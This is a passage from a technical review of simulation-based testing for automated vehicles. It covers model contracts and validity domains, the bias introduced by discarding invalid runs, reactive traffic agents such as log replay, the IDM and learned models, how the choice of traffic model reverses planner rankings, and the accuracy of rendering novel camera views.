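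For the lane change at 3.5 m/s², the commanded angle rises to 0.51°, and the front-wheel angle may reach 0.53°. The combination with the single-track model no longer refines the test case's contract, but the combination with the double-track model does. Refinement also lets testers replace a model with a supplier's new version without a fresh comparison for every test case, provided the new version's contract refines the old one.

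Suppose that the testers now want to cover a swerve at 8.5 m/s², for which the software has to command 1.23°. Neither vehicle model is suitable. In the eight-step method, the testers would have to stop or use another test bench. With contracts, they can use the quotient to work out what a new vehicle model would have to achieve alongside the existing actuator model:

$$C_{tc} / C_1 = \big(A_{tc} \cap G_1,\;\; (A_1 \cap G_{tc}) \cup \neg(A_{tc} \cap G_1)\big).$$

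The developers of the new model may assume that commands stay within 1.23° and that the actuator model meets its guarantee, so the front wheels turn by at most 1.25°. Up to that angle, the new model must give the car's position to within 0.5 m. The testers can send this requirement to a developer unchanged.

Contracts also supply the conditions for the check in the pseudocode. Braun and colleagues propose generating monitors from the contracts. These small programs insert the values from a run into the contract's conditions and report the variable and time step of any violation. The monitor for the single-track model checks that $|\delta(t)| \le 0.43°$ at every step. Testers need this monitor even when the contracts matched before the run, because the software may steer more sharply than the test case's contract allows.

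In a purely simulated run, a monitor can check the assumption but not the guarantee, because there is no real car whose position can be compared with the simulated one. A digital twin is a model that engineers keep updating with data from a particular real system, so they have real data to compare it with. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) argues for applying design-stage validation methods during operation too, since most of the data these methods need is available then.

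### What the contracts leave out

Braun and colleagues acknowledge that any description of what an automated vehicle may encounter is incomplete, so the contracts are incomplete too. If a contract has no variable for crosswind, the monitor will not raise an alert when a gust pushes the car sideways.

Braun and colleagues also assume that the connections between models are perfect. If two computers run different parts of a simulation, the network between them adds a delay that neither model's contract includes. Testers could perhaps represent the delay as a model with its own contract, but Braun and colleagues leave this for future work.

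A validity domain may also have gaps. A list of ranges, one for each variable, always describes a convex domain, meaning one that contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. Suppose a vehicle model is accurate when the steering moves back and forth slowly or very quickly, but not at about one cycle per second, where the real car sways most. A single range covering both the slow and the very quick steering would include the gap, so the monitor would wrongly accept a run that falls into it.

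Learned components do not fit well into these contracts either. If a neural network that simulates a camera produces accurate images 99% of the time, a contract that guarantees accuracy is false. Braun and colleagues suggest probabilistic contracts but do not develop them. They also had not yet tried the contract approach on working simulation models. Someone would have to write a contract for every model and every test case.

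The coupling problem was still unsolved in 2026. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five frameworks for judging whether a simulation can be trusted. All five assess single models, and none has a systematic method for assessing combined models.

Barbedienne and colleagues considered measuring how strongly each model affects the final output, so that engineers could concentrate on the influential ones. Most available methods vary parameters rather than whole models. The Morris method, for example, changes one parameter at a time from several starting points. With 40 parameters and ten starting points, it needs $10 \times 41 = 410$ runs. An assembly of physical models stops working when one is missing, so engineers can't remove a model and observe what changes, as researchers often do with parts of neural networks. Barbedienne and colleagues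 suggest replacing a model with a cruder version, though they know of no established way to do this.

### How to measure validity

A guarantee such as "correct to 0.3 m" is useful only if engineers agree that position error is the right thing to measure. When Steimle and colleagues wrote, most kinds of model had no accepted metric, and they knew of no attempt to develop one for emulated elements. There is still little agreement. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies in 2026, and the most common metric, a comparison of speeds, appeared in only 36. Collision rates appeared in 26, and pass rates or human-intervention rates in eight, although these metrics are the closest to what a test result states. Another 23 studies reported no metric.

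Sagmeister and colleagues found no standard procedure for validating vehicle models, even though these are supposed to be the easy case. In their racing-car study, the choice of metric determined which of two models appeared more valid. The simplified model, which left out the shift of weight between the wheels, misjudged the car's largest deviation from its intended path by about 0.2 m, twice the error of the detailed model. A second metric averages the squared difference between the simulated and real deviations over the whole lap, counting differences more heavily where the real car deviated more. By that metric, the simplified model was about 9% better than the detailed one.

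Biglari and Denil (2025), in *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)*, avoid comparing outputs directly. They count a simple model as valid wherever it leads to the same decision as a detailed one. If $m_s$ is the simple model, $m_h$ the detailed one and $D$ the rule that turns a model's output into a decision, the validity domain is

$$\mathcal{V} = \{x : D(m_s(x)) = D(m_h(x))\},$$

where $x$ is a traffic situation.

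In their example, six cars surround the ego vehicle on a three-lane motorway. The simple model extrapolates each car's position at constant acceleration, while the detailed model gives each car its own controller. For each surrounding car, a search finds the distance beyond which both models lead to the same decision about changing lanes, then does the same for speed and acceleration. The search halves the remaining range at every step, so eight steps are enough to locate a boundary to within 1 m in a 200 m range.

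Such a search is efficient only if the domain has no gaps, which is also a difficulty with contracts. Biglari and Denil also measure agreement with a detailed model rather than with reality, and they caution against generalising from a single case study. In tests with open behaviour, the decision rule is part of the vehicle's software, so testers may have to search for the domain again after every update. Still, a domain defined by decisions probably suits testers better than one defined by centimetres of position error, because a test result depends more on the manoeuvre than on small differences in the path.

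### When the readings themselves are wrong

The check takes its operating conditions from the simulation. Once a model has left its validity domain, these values may be wrong, including the one that should reveal the exit. Suppose testers accept a linear tyre model up to a slip angle of 0.04 radians, and a tyre has to supply 2,041 N to keep the car on its path. With the example values used earlier for the magic formula, a realistic tyre supplies this force at a slip angle of 0.05 radians, which is outside the domain. The linear model supplies it at 0.037 radians, so the check raises no alert.

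Testers can solve this with a safety margin if they know how accurate the reading is inside the domain. When the realistic tyre reaches the limit of 0.04 radians, the linear tyre supplies the same force at 0.033 radians. An alarm set at 0.033 would therefore detect the exit, because the reading of 0.037 would trigger it. More generally, if a reading is correct to within $\eta$ inside the domain, an alarm set at the limit minus $\eta$ goes off no later than the exit, because the reading stays that accurate until then.

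The margin must also cover changes between time steps. In the 2.5-second lane change, the lateral acceleration changes by up to 8.8 m/s² per second, or 0.18 m/s² in a step of 0.02 seconds. If the reading is accurate to within 0.2 m/s², the alarm for the single-track model should be set at about 2.6 m/s² instead of 3. Testers would then reject lane changes that take between 2.7 and 2.9 seconds, even though the model is valid for them.

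A margin doesn't help if the check omits the quantity that is wrong. For example, if the simulated road has more grip than the real one, every acceleration can look acceptable. The alarm also shows only that the model left its domain, not how far, because later readings may be too inaccurate. To get a better idea of how far, testers can feed the recorded steering commands into the double-track model. This is quicker than a complete rerun, but the software might have steered differently if it had controlled that model from the start.

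### How discarding invalid runs distorts the results

Suppose testers run 1,000 test cases. The ego vehicle brakes in 900 of them, with 9 collisions, and changes lanes in the other 100, with 5 collisions. Assume that suitable models would have produced the same collisions, so the true rate is $14/1{,}000 = 1.4\%$. If every lane change leaves the validity domain and the testers follow the rule about invalid results by discarding those runs, they report $9/900 = 1.0\%$, which makes the vehicle appear safer than it is.

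More runs do not remove this error. With ten times as many, the testers would get 90 collisions in 9,000 braking runs, which is still 1.0% but with a narrower confidence interval. The error also affects comparisons between software versions. If an older version always brakes and collides in 1.0% of runs, the new version will appear equally safe, because the testers have discarded the runs with the manoeuvre in which it is worse.

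Statisticians have a similar problem when they test methods of data analysis on simulated data and a method fails to produce an answer. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 482 articles with such simulations. Only 23% mentioned missing results, and 14% explained how the researchers had handled them. A well-known rule for choosing sample sizes in medical research, which requires ten events per variable, comes from a paper with more than 8,000 citations. Later research found that the paper's results depended on how the researchers had treated runs that failed to converge.

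Pawel and colleagues recommend always reporting how many results are missing, even if none are. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether nothing was missing or nobody looked. In the driving example, the testers could report that they discarded 100 of 1,000 runs, all of them lane changes. Readers could then work out that the overall collision rate is between 0.9% (if none of the discarded runs would have ended in a collision) and 10.9% (if all of them would have). That range is wide but contains the true value, while 1.0% alone is misleading. The testers could also limit their claim to runs in which the vehicle brakes, for which 1.0% is correct.

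Testers can rerun every discarded case with a better model. This works if the test case determines the manoeuvre, because the same 100 cases then produce lane changes again and the testers recover the full collision rate of 1.4%. If the vehicle instead has a 10% chance of changing lanes in every run, rerunning removes hardly any of the bias. About 90 of the 100 reruns will be braking runs, which the testers will accept. The final set will then contain about 990 braking runs and 10 lane changes, with an expected collision rate of 1.04%.

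Testers can avoid this bias by using the double-track model for all 1,000 runs. With cost values per run of 4 for the double-track model and 3 for the single-track model, the total rises from 3,400 to 4,000, which seems a modest increase for an unbiased result. If testers still discard runs selectively, safety margins make the bias worse because they lead testers to reject more lane changes.

### Failures that the simulator produces

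Some newer simulators, such as generative world models, have no validity domain that anyone could write down. A generative world model is a neural network that produces the road scene during the test, in response to the ego vehicle's actions. It can generate rare and dangerous situations, but some of the apparent failures are artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the simulated road map. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for deciding which of these runs to count as evidence.

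WM-Cov distinguishes the conditions that testers requested, those that actually occurred, and those for which there is valid evidence. If $\Omega_{req}$ is the set of requested conditions and $\Omega_{valid}$ the set with valid evidence, the valid coverage is

$$C_{valid} = \frac{|\Omega_{valid} \cap \Omega_{req}|}{|\Omega_{req}|}.$$

Suppose testers request 20 combinations of weather and traffic, 16 occur, and 12 produce valid evidence. Valid coverage is then 60%. Each run also gets a label. Plausible runs can be failures, dangerous situations without a confirmed failure, or safe drives. Repeated failures of the same kind count only once towards the variety of failures. Artefacts and runs in which the requested conditions never arose do not count.

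A scoring rule then selects runs that are dangerous, realistic and different from those already chosen, and penalises likely artefacts. Testing can stop when the share of artefacts is low and new runs add little valid coverage, reveal few new types of failure, and no longer change the estimated failure rate much.

Cui and colleagues first applied this to 1,219 events from a traffic simulation. They labelled 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid dangerous situations and the other 690 (57%) as artefacts. They also built a mixed pool of events to imitate the output of a world model. The table compares ways of choosing 100 events from each pool. Coverage is a score for how many categories, and pairs of categories, the chosen events include.

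| Events chosen | Valid failures, traffic simulation | Artefacts, traffic simulation | Coverage, traffic simulation | Valid failures, mixed pool | Artefacts, mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 | 55 | 0.24 | 71 | 7 |
| By risk only | 100 | 0 | 0.09 | 61 | 25 |
| By coverage only | 17 | 58 | 0.24 | 47 | 2 |
| By WM-Cov | 99 | 0 | 0.23 | 76 | 0 |

The high share of artefacts is the most useful finding, because testers who counted every alarming event as a failure would have greatly overestimated the number of failures. The comparison of selection methods is weaker evidence. Choosing by risk alone also avoided every artefact in the traffic simulation, probably because the valid failures there were collisions and the artefacts were hard braking. In the mixed pool, WM-Cov selected no artefacts even when they made up 55% of the events, but its score heavily penalises events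 labelled as artefacts, so the result depends on good labels.

The researchers also tried the accounting on DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images for the driving software. They made 360 requests, using two driving systems, six descriptions of the weather and traffic, and two durations. These produced 304 complete runs and 56 partial ones. The share of complete runs fell from 97% at 5 seconds to 72% at 7.5 seconds. Ignoring the partial runs would therefore leave testers with too little evidence about longer drives, much as discarding lane changes leaves too little evidence about lane changes. In one group of requests, the driving system never responded, so those runs provide no information about its safety. The study did not test whether the images were realistic or how often either system fails.

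To check the labels, the researchers reviewed a sample of 141 events. The exact labels agreed in only 41% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreements were mainly about which failures were duplicates. The labels agreed perfectly on which events were artefacts, but the reviewers had developed the method and were using their own criteria.

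## How should simulated traffic respond when the vehicle departs from the expected course?

The other road users in a simulation are models too, and an unexpected manoeuvre can take them outside their validity domains. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than expected, the car behind it should respond as a real driver would, but usually nobody knows how a real driver would respond, because none was behind the vehicle when it braked. Testers can leave the other cars on recorded paths, or control them with a written rule or a neural network trained on recorded traffic.

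### Replaying a recorded drive

In log replay, every road user except the ego vehicle moves exactly as it did in a recording. An earlier section wrote the others' next state as $s_{i+1} = \pi_o(q_i, s_i)$, where $q_i$ is the ego vehicle's state. Log replay replaces this with

$$s_{i+1} = r_{i+1},$$

where $r$ is the recorded state. The ego vehicle's state has dropped out, so nothing it does can affect the others. The test is still a closed loop, because the ego vehicle's own movement changes the distances it has to deal with.

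In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) present nuPlan, a simulator built around 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities. They describe log replay as a near-perfect recreation of the recorded data, but warn that the simulation quickly diverges if the ego vehicle acts differently from the recorded vehicle.

Suppose testers recreate a cut-in from a recording. The recorded vehicle was driving at 120 km/h, and a second car was following 42 m behind at the same speed. When a third car cut in ahead, the recorded driver braked at 2.5 m/s² for four seconds, slowing to 84 km/h. The driver behind braked in the same way one second later. Because each car slowed by 10 m/s, the one-second delay shortened the gap by 10 m, to 32 m.

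The automated vehicle under test anticipates the cut-in and brakes exactly as the human driver did, but four seconds earlier. The replayed car still brakes at its recorded time, which is now five seconds after the ego vehicle. Avoiding a collision would require a gap of $10 \times 5 = 50$ m, but the gap is only 42 m. The replayed car therefore drives into the ego vehicle about 6.5 seconds after the ego vehicle started to brake, at a closing speed of 23 km/h. With these numbers, braking more than 3.2 seconds earlier than the human driver leads to a collision, even though earlier braking is more cautious.

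A scoring rule can avoid penalising the ego vehicle for collisions that are not its fault, as the nuPlan score does. But testers still do not learn what would have happened if the driver behind had reacted to the ego vehicle.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The commonest written rule for a reactive agent is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000) to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $d$ to the vehicle ahead, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing in:

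$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^2\right], \qquad d^* = d_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

On an empty road only the first two terms matter, and the car accelerates until it reaches its desired speed $v_0$. The last term makes it brake when the gap is smaller than the desired gap $d^*$. The desired gap consists of a minimum distance $d_0$, a time headway $T$, and an extra allowance when the car is closing in on the one ahead. The remaining parameters are the maximum acceleration $a$ and a comfortable deceleration $b$.

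For comparison with log replay, an IDM car now follows the ego vehicle in the example, with $v_0 = 150$ km/h, $d_0 = 2$ m, $T = 0.9$ s, $a = 1$ m/s² and $b = 2$ m/s². These values were chosen to give a steady gap of 42 m at 120 km/h. The table starts when the ego vehicle begins to brake.

| Time | Gap to replayed car | Gap to IDM car | Acceleration of IDM car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 42 m | 42 m | 0 |
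| 2 s | 37 m | 38 m | −1.9 m/s² |
| 4 s | 22 m | 32 m | −2.4 m/s² |
| 6 s | 3 m | 28 m | −0.5 m/s² |
| 6.5 s | Collision | 28 m | −0.4 m/s² |

The IDM car ends up following at 84 km/h with a gap of about 24 m. Karnchanachari and colleagues use IDM agents in nuPlan because these agents reduce false collisions and allow scenarios to play out for longer.

The rule also responds sensibly to danger, and Treiber and colleagues call the model collision-free. They show that when an IDM car approaches a standing obstacle and would need a constant deceleration $b_k$ to stop in time, it brakes at roughly $b_k^2/b$. With $b = 2$ m/s², a car that needs 1 m/s² starts by braking gently at 0.5 m/s², and one that needs 4 m/s² brakes at 8 m/s² to bring the situation back under control.

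The IDM is collision-free partly because its equation has no limit on braking. If the ego vehicle has slowed to 80 km/h behind a lorry and pulls out 15 m in front of an IDM car travelling at 130 km/h, the desired gap jumps to 212 m and the equation returns a deceleration of about 199 m/s², more than twenty times what tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. A real driver who took one second to react would close 14 of the 15 metres before braking. The test should end in a crash, but the ego vehicle passes unless the simulator's developers have capped the braking.

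Treiber and colleagues chose to model only single-lane traffic, so an IDM car responds to whatever is directly ahead of it and cannot swerve, make room for a merging vehicle or give way out of politeness. In nuPlan, the IDM agents follow the centre line of their lane. Pedestrians and cyclists often behave uncooperatively and are hard to model, so Karnchanachari and colleagues replay their recorded movements, which do not change in response to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle reaches a crossing two seconds later than the recorded car did, a pedestrian who waited for that car may step out in front of the ego vehicle.

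### Learned agents

A neural network can learn from recordings how drivers respond to one another in all directions. Some of these models predict a vehicle's next short movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. Others are diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine it step by step into a set of paths.

Developers have usually judged these models by how realistic the traffic looks. In the best-known competition, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the model controls every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, and scores well if the traffic resembles the recording. This imitates a test poorly, because in a test the ego vehicle runs its own software. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, therefore measured what happens when the model controls all the traffic except the ego vehicle.

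They needed ego vehicles that departed from the recording but still drove plausibly. For each recorded scene, they ran a planner 16 times without navigation information and with increased randomness. They used rules to filter out paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road or caused no conflict, and people checked the rest. This produced 2,636 scenarios, each with eight seconds of simulated driving. In 937 the ego vehicle roughly follows the recorded path at a different speed, in 900 it is displaced sideways (by a lane change, for example), and in 799 it heads in another direction.

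When the researchers replayed the recorded traffic around these ego vehicles, at least one car collided with the ego vehicle in 83.46% of the scenarios. This confirms that the other cars have to react. However, the researchers had selected the scenarios for conflict, so the figure does not estimate how often log replay fails in everyday testing.

The comparison of learned models uses two protocols. In the realism protocol, the model moves all vehicles at every step, as in the Waymo competition. In the reactive protocol, the ego vehicle follows a fixed, deviating path, and the model moves only the other vehicles and is given the ego vehicle's position up to the present. The metric is the average number of vehicles per scenario that collide with the ego vehicle through their own fault. Each vehicle is counted at most once, at its first contact. A vehicle is at fault if its front bumper hits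 the ego vehicle, if the ego vehicle is standing still, or if the other vehicle has already left the road. It is not at fault if it is stationary or if the ego vehicle runs into it from behind.

| Traffic model | Average distance from the recording | Collisions, model controls everyone | Collisions, ego vehicle independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG (diffusion) | 1.94 m | 0.2527 | 0.6195 |
| VBD (diffusion) | 1.16 m | 0.0819 | 0.2276 |
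| MTR (motion prediction) | 2.55 m | 0.0781 | 0.1457 |
| SMART (next movement) | 0.80 m | 0.0125 | 0.1419 |
| CATK (SMART with further training) | 0.80 m | 0.0095 | 0.1426 |
| TrajTok (next movement) | 0.83 m | 0.0099 | 0.1407 |
| Log replay | | | 0.9829 |

For SMART, the count rises from 0.0125 to 0.1419, or from about one collision in 80 scenarios to one in seven. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that controls every vehicle can coordinate them, since the ego vehicle is certain to make the move planned for it, while an independent ego vehicle may do something else. Such situations are also less common in the model's training data, which contain only what drivers actually did.

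Part of the elevenfold rise occurs because the reactive protocol is harder, not because of poor reactions. A model that controls the ego vehicle tends to keep it near the recorded path, where there was no conflict. Log replay on the same deviating paths is a fairer comparison, and SMART produces about 86% fewer collisions than log replay does. The ego vehicle in this benchmark also never reacts to other road users, whereas a real automated vehicle would help to avoid some of the remaining collisions.

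A closer fit to recordings does not ensure better reactions. MTR strays further from the recording than CTG but causes less than a quarter as many collisions, and it also causes fewer than VBD. CATK fits slightly better than SMART and reacts slightly worse, but a difference of 0.0007 is negligible. The two qualities are still related, as the three models with the closest fit also have the fewest collisions. Testers who choose a traffic model by its realism score will probably avoid the worst models, but they still need to measure its reactions separately.

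Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the ego vehicle sets off on a ramp earlier than in the recording and merges in front of another car. When CTG controls the other car, it continues almost as recorded and hits the ego vehicle. With CATK, it slows down but not enough to avoid a crash, and with TrajTok, it brakes in time. The same merge would count as a crash in two simulations and a success in the third, even though the ego vehicle behaved identically in all three.

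Some of the successful reactions may also be physically unrealistic. SMART's vehicles accelerated or braked at more than 6 m/s² in 9.74% of time steps, compared with 0.16% for the recorded traffic. As with the IDM, a simulated car that brakes impossibly hard can hide the ego vehicle's mistake.

The results also depend on how often the model recalculates. All the figures above are for two updates per second, so a simulated car at 120 km/h can travel 17 m before it responds to a change in the ego vehicle's driving. More frequent updates generally reduced collisions, but for some models they also let small errors accumulate.

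### When a different traffic model reverses the ranking

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *nuPlan-R* that the way simulated traffic behaves can change testers' opinion of the ego vehicle. They replaced nuPlan's IDM agents with learned ones and scored the same planners in both kinds of traffic. To save computing time, they applied the learned model only to the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, judging by distance, relative speed and direction. The other vehicles replayed the recording.

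Two of the planners differ greatly in design. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that generates several candidate paths along the lane, with speeds from the IDM, simulates each one and picks the best. PlanTF is a neural network that imitates human drivers. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort. One set of scenarios was chosen at random, and the other focuses on rare, difficult situations.

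| Ego vehicle | Random set, IDM traffic | Random set, learned traffic | Hard set, IDM traffic | Hard set, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PlanTF | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Recorded human drive | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

On the hard set, PDM-Closed leads PlanTF by almost 15 points in IDM traffic but trails it by 6 in learned traffic, although neither planner changed between the tests. A company that required a score of 70 would approve only PDM-Closed if it tested in IDM traffic and only PlanTF if it tested in learned traffic. Because the score depends on both the planner and the traffic model, a report that omits the traffic model is incomplete.

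At most one of the two rankings can match how the planners would rank in real traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues had already warned that IDM traffic might give an unfair advantage to a planner that also uses the IDM. Peng and colleagues likewise conclude that rule-based planners benefit from the simplified traffic and that their own benchmark is fairer.

The recorded human drive can be used to check this, because it is the only course of the ego vehicle for which we know how real traffic responded. A good traffic model should therefore barely change its score. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) scored the human drive in 1,118 other nuPlan scenarios. It got 93.5 with replayed traffic but only 80.3 with IDM traffic. Its collision score fell by the same 13.2 points, so IDM cars evidently drove into places where the real ones had held back. The learned traffic looks much better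 by this test, with the human drive scoring 94.25 on the random set.

The check is easier for nuPlan-R to pass than it appears, because many of its vehicles replay the recording and so fit the human drive automatically. The learned traffic may also be biased. Its agents and PlanTF both imitate human drivers, and presumably both learned from the same data. A planner may therefore do well because it shares the agents' habits, which is the reverse of the objection to IDM traffic.

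The figures from Jaeger and colleagues help a little here. PDM-Closed scored 92.8 in replayed traffic and 92.1 in IDM traffic, so its strength in ordinary scenarios does not depend on meeting other IDM cars. PlanTF's score dropped from 84.6 in replayed traffic to 76.1 in IDM traffic. IDM traffic seems more likely to understate PlanTF's ability than to overstate PDM-Closed's, at least outside the hard set.

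The reversal also depends on which measure testers use. Even in learned traffic, PDM-Closed has a slightly higher success rate than PlanTF on the hard set, at 80.88% to 79.41%, where success means avoiding a major failure such as a severe collision. PlanTF leads by 67.28% to 46.69% when every core measure has to reach at least half of its maximum score.

In practice, a single test case should be run with more than one traffic model, and its result treated as undecided if the verdict depends on the model. On the random set, PDM-Closed beats PlanTF in both kinds of traffic, so that result deserves more confidence than either ranking on the hard set. Two models can still agree because they share a mistake, so the simulated traffic also needs to be compared with real drivers' reactions.

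### The case for traffic that does not react

Some researchers who know the faults of log replay still choose it for testing. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) use reactive agents to train an ego vehicle but log replay to test it. They argue that if the test used reactive agents, its result would reflect both the quality of the ego vehicle and the accuracy of the traffic model. The reversed ranking in nuPlan-R illustrates this problem. Log replay gives everyone the same reproducible benchmark.

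Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, made the same choice for 800 scenarios recorded by roadside cameras at 15 junctions in Beijing. They argue that making everyone react at such crowded junctions would be inefficient and impractical on a large scale. They also consider existing reactive models immature and liable to become unstable at dense junctions, and see no robust criteria for judging whether the interactions are realistic.

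Experiments by Yadav and Meisen support the worry about stability. They trained one version of their ego vehicle among learned agents and another among replayed cars. In the first second of a test, the version trained among learned agents had at least 23% fewer collisions. Between four and six seconds, the version trained among replayed cars did better. Yadav and Meisen suspect that learned agents drift or turn passive over time, while replayed cars keep driving as their human drivers did. Training with a half-and-half mixture worked best overall. When the simulation updated once per second, 2.00% of test drives ended in a collision after mixed training, compared with 2.10% after training only among learned agents and 2.24% after training only among replayed cars.

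Still, the argument about separating the errors is weaker than it sounds, because log replay is also a traffic model, one in which nobody reacts, and its errors affect the score. These errors are easier to understand than a neural network's and are the same in every run, but they don't affect all vehicles equally. They hardly affect a vehicle that drives like the recorded human, but one that brakes four seconds earlier gets hit from behind.

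The errors can also favour the ego vehicle. Yadav and Meisen mention that, in training, an ego vehicle can learn to wait passively for a gap that the recording guarantees, instead of negotiating for one. The same gap can produce a false pass in a test. If a driver on the motorway made room for the recorded car, the replayed driver will make room for any vehicle that arrives at that moment, even if it drives aggressively.

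Log replay therefore works best when the ego vehicle stays close to the recorded course. In the early-braking example, braking one second earlier than in the recording shrinks the gap to 22 m, which is tight but harmless, and braking four seconds earlier causes a crash. During a run, testers could calculate how an IDM car would accelerate in place of each replayed car, and stop relying on the replay once the two accelerations differ by more than, say, 1 m/s². In the example, that would happen about one second after the ego vehicle starts to brake. Testers could still use the run up to that moment and repeat the rest with reactive agents.

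### Camera images away from the recorded path

The planners in nuPlan receive the exact positions of other vehicles. A complete driving system has to find those vehicles in camera images, but a recording contains only images taken along the recorded car's path. If the ego vehicle moves into the next lane, there are no images from its new position.

Shifting the recorded picture sideways does not reproduce the view from a new position. If the camera moves 3.5 m to the left, the direction to an object 20 m ahead changes by about 10°, but the direction to one 100 m ahead changes by only 2°. The new view may also include a motorcycle that a lorry hid in the recording. Processing cannot recover the motorcycle unless another camera or sensor picked it up.

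Most current methods reconstruct the scene in three dimensions. In the popular technique of Gaussian splatting, a program represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones. It can then render the scene from a new position. Generative models also fill in whatever is missing, based on what such scenes usually look like.

To measure the error, researchers need a real photograph taken from the new position at the same moment. For *MV2*, Dharavath, Mukkamala and colleagues (2026) obtained such photographs by driving a car and a scooter side by side through traffic in separate lanes, with synchronised cameras, while a drone filmed from above. They reconstructed each scene from the car's central camera and compared the rendered images with real ones. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio for the most accurate of eight methods.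 A drop of 10 decibels means that the mean squared error of the pixels is ten times as large.

| Position of the rendered view | Peak signal-to-noise ratio | Squared error compared with the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| On the recorded path | 27.01 dB | 1 |
| Another camera on the same car | 25.44 dB | 1.4 times |
| Scooter in the other lane | 20.23 dB | 4.8 times |

Dharavath and colleagues conclude that even a simple lane change would look unrealistic. They used a single camera and no laser scanner, so a well-equipped test car might do better. But they saw similar damage when they rendered views from a neighbouring lane in Waymo's recordings. Moving objects cause part of the problem. In a separate comparison of views from the scooter, using exact outlines of the vehicles and pedestrians instead of automatically estimated ones raised the ratio from 21.24 to 24.29 dB.

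Without a second vehicle, there is no real image to compare with the rendered one, so researchers often check whether the rendered images as a set have the same statistical properties as real ones. *Drive2Gauss* (2026) used such measures to compare several methods with the camera shifted by 1, 2 and 4 m, and all of them performed worse as the shift grew. *GA-Drive* (2026) reports that four reconstruction methods produced obvious artefacts during a gradual lane change of 4 m.

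Generative models tend to perform better in these comparisons. *GeoDrive* (2025) reports better scores than a reconstruction method on shifted paths, and *ReCamDriving* (2025) reports stable results at distances where earlier methods, some of them generative, became sharply worse. But a realistic image may not show what was actually there. For example, a generative model can draw a convincing empty lane where the motorcycle was. Testers must also account for artefacts that look like dangerous events, the problem that WM-Cov addresses.

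*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes placing the traffic signs from a detailed map into views shifted by 1, 2 and 3 m and counting how many are recognisable where they should be. This check is meant to catch distortions that matter a great deal to perception software but that ordinary image measures often miss. For example, a sign or car shown at the wrong distance changes few pixels.

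Another solution is to avoid recorded images. Yu and colleagues judged synthesised views insufficient for closed-loop tests, so they built digital copies of their 15 junctions in the simulator CARLA and inserted the recorded traffic. A graphics program can render such a copy from any position, so image quality does not drop when the vehicle changes lanes. However, the images are equally artificial from every position, and each junction took considerable manual work.

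### Rendering the alternatives in advance

Reconstruction is also slow if a simulator has to render new images at every step. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, propose a compromise in which all the rendering takes place before the test. It has two stages:

1. The driving system receives real recorded images and plans its path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation carries out the plan among IDM cars, without further input from the driving system, and yields a score $s_1$ and an end position $\hat x$.
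2. The driving system receives rendered images from several positions around the place where the human driver was after four seconds. From each position $x^i$ it plans another four seconds, which earns a score $s_2^i$.

The positions lie up to 2 m to either side of the human's end point, at intervals of 0.5 m, and at intervals of 5 m along the road. Those nearest to where the driving system itself would have ended up count most:

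$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat w^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat w^i = \frac{w^i}{\sum_j w^j}, \qquad w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The second stage shows whether the system can recover from a small deviation, which an ordinary open-loop test cannot show. The stages need no step-by-step interaction, so computers can evaluate many positions in parallel.

Cao and colleagues compared the combined score with a full closed-loop simulation for 83 planners. The combined score accounted for 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores ($R^2 = 0.8$), compared with 70% for the best open-loop alternative, and needed a sixth as many interactions with the simulated environment as the closed-loop simulation did. These results support the two-stage scheme, but the planners worked from exact positions in nuPlan, without cameras, so the comparison does not show whether the rendered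 images are good enough. The closed-loop scores are also simulated, and nobody has yet compared either set of scores with driving on real roads.

The method does not cover unexpected lane changes. If the human stayed in the lane and the driving system moves over by a full lane width of 3.5 m, it ends up 1.5 m outside the outermost rendered position. The weights always add up to 1, so the nearest positions still determine the entire second-stage score, however far away they are. Testers would therefore get a normal-looking score for a place where the vehicle never was. To prevent this, they can also record the distance from $\hat x$ to the nearest $x^i$ and reject the score if that distance is too large.

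## How can a planned scenario be made to happen when the vehicle may not play its part?

A test can fail to produce the planned scenario even if every simulation model in it is accurate. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recreated a cut-in from highD, a set of recordings of German motorway traffic, with the driving system Apollo in control of the ego vehicle. In the recording, the gap was 7 m when the other car began to move over. In the simulation it was about 36 m, because Apollo had detected the car and slowed down. At 120 km/h, those gaps are equivalent to following 0.2 and 1.1 seconds behind the car. Two further tests were similarly mild. In one, the car ahead was 143 m away when it left the ego vehicle's lane, and in the other, Apollo was supposed to follow a car but never came closer than 120.5 m.

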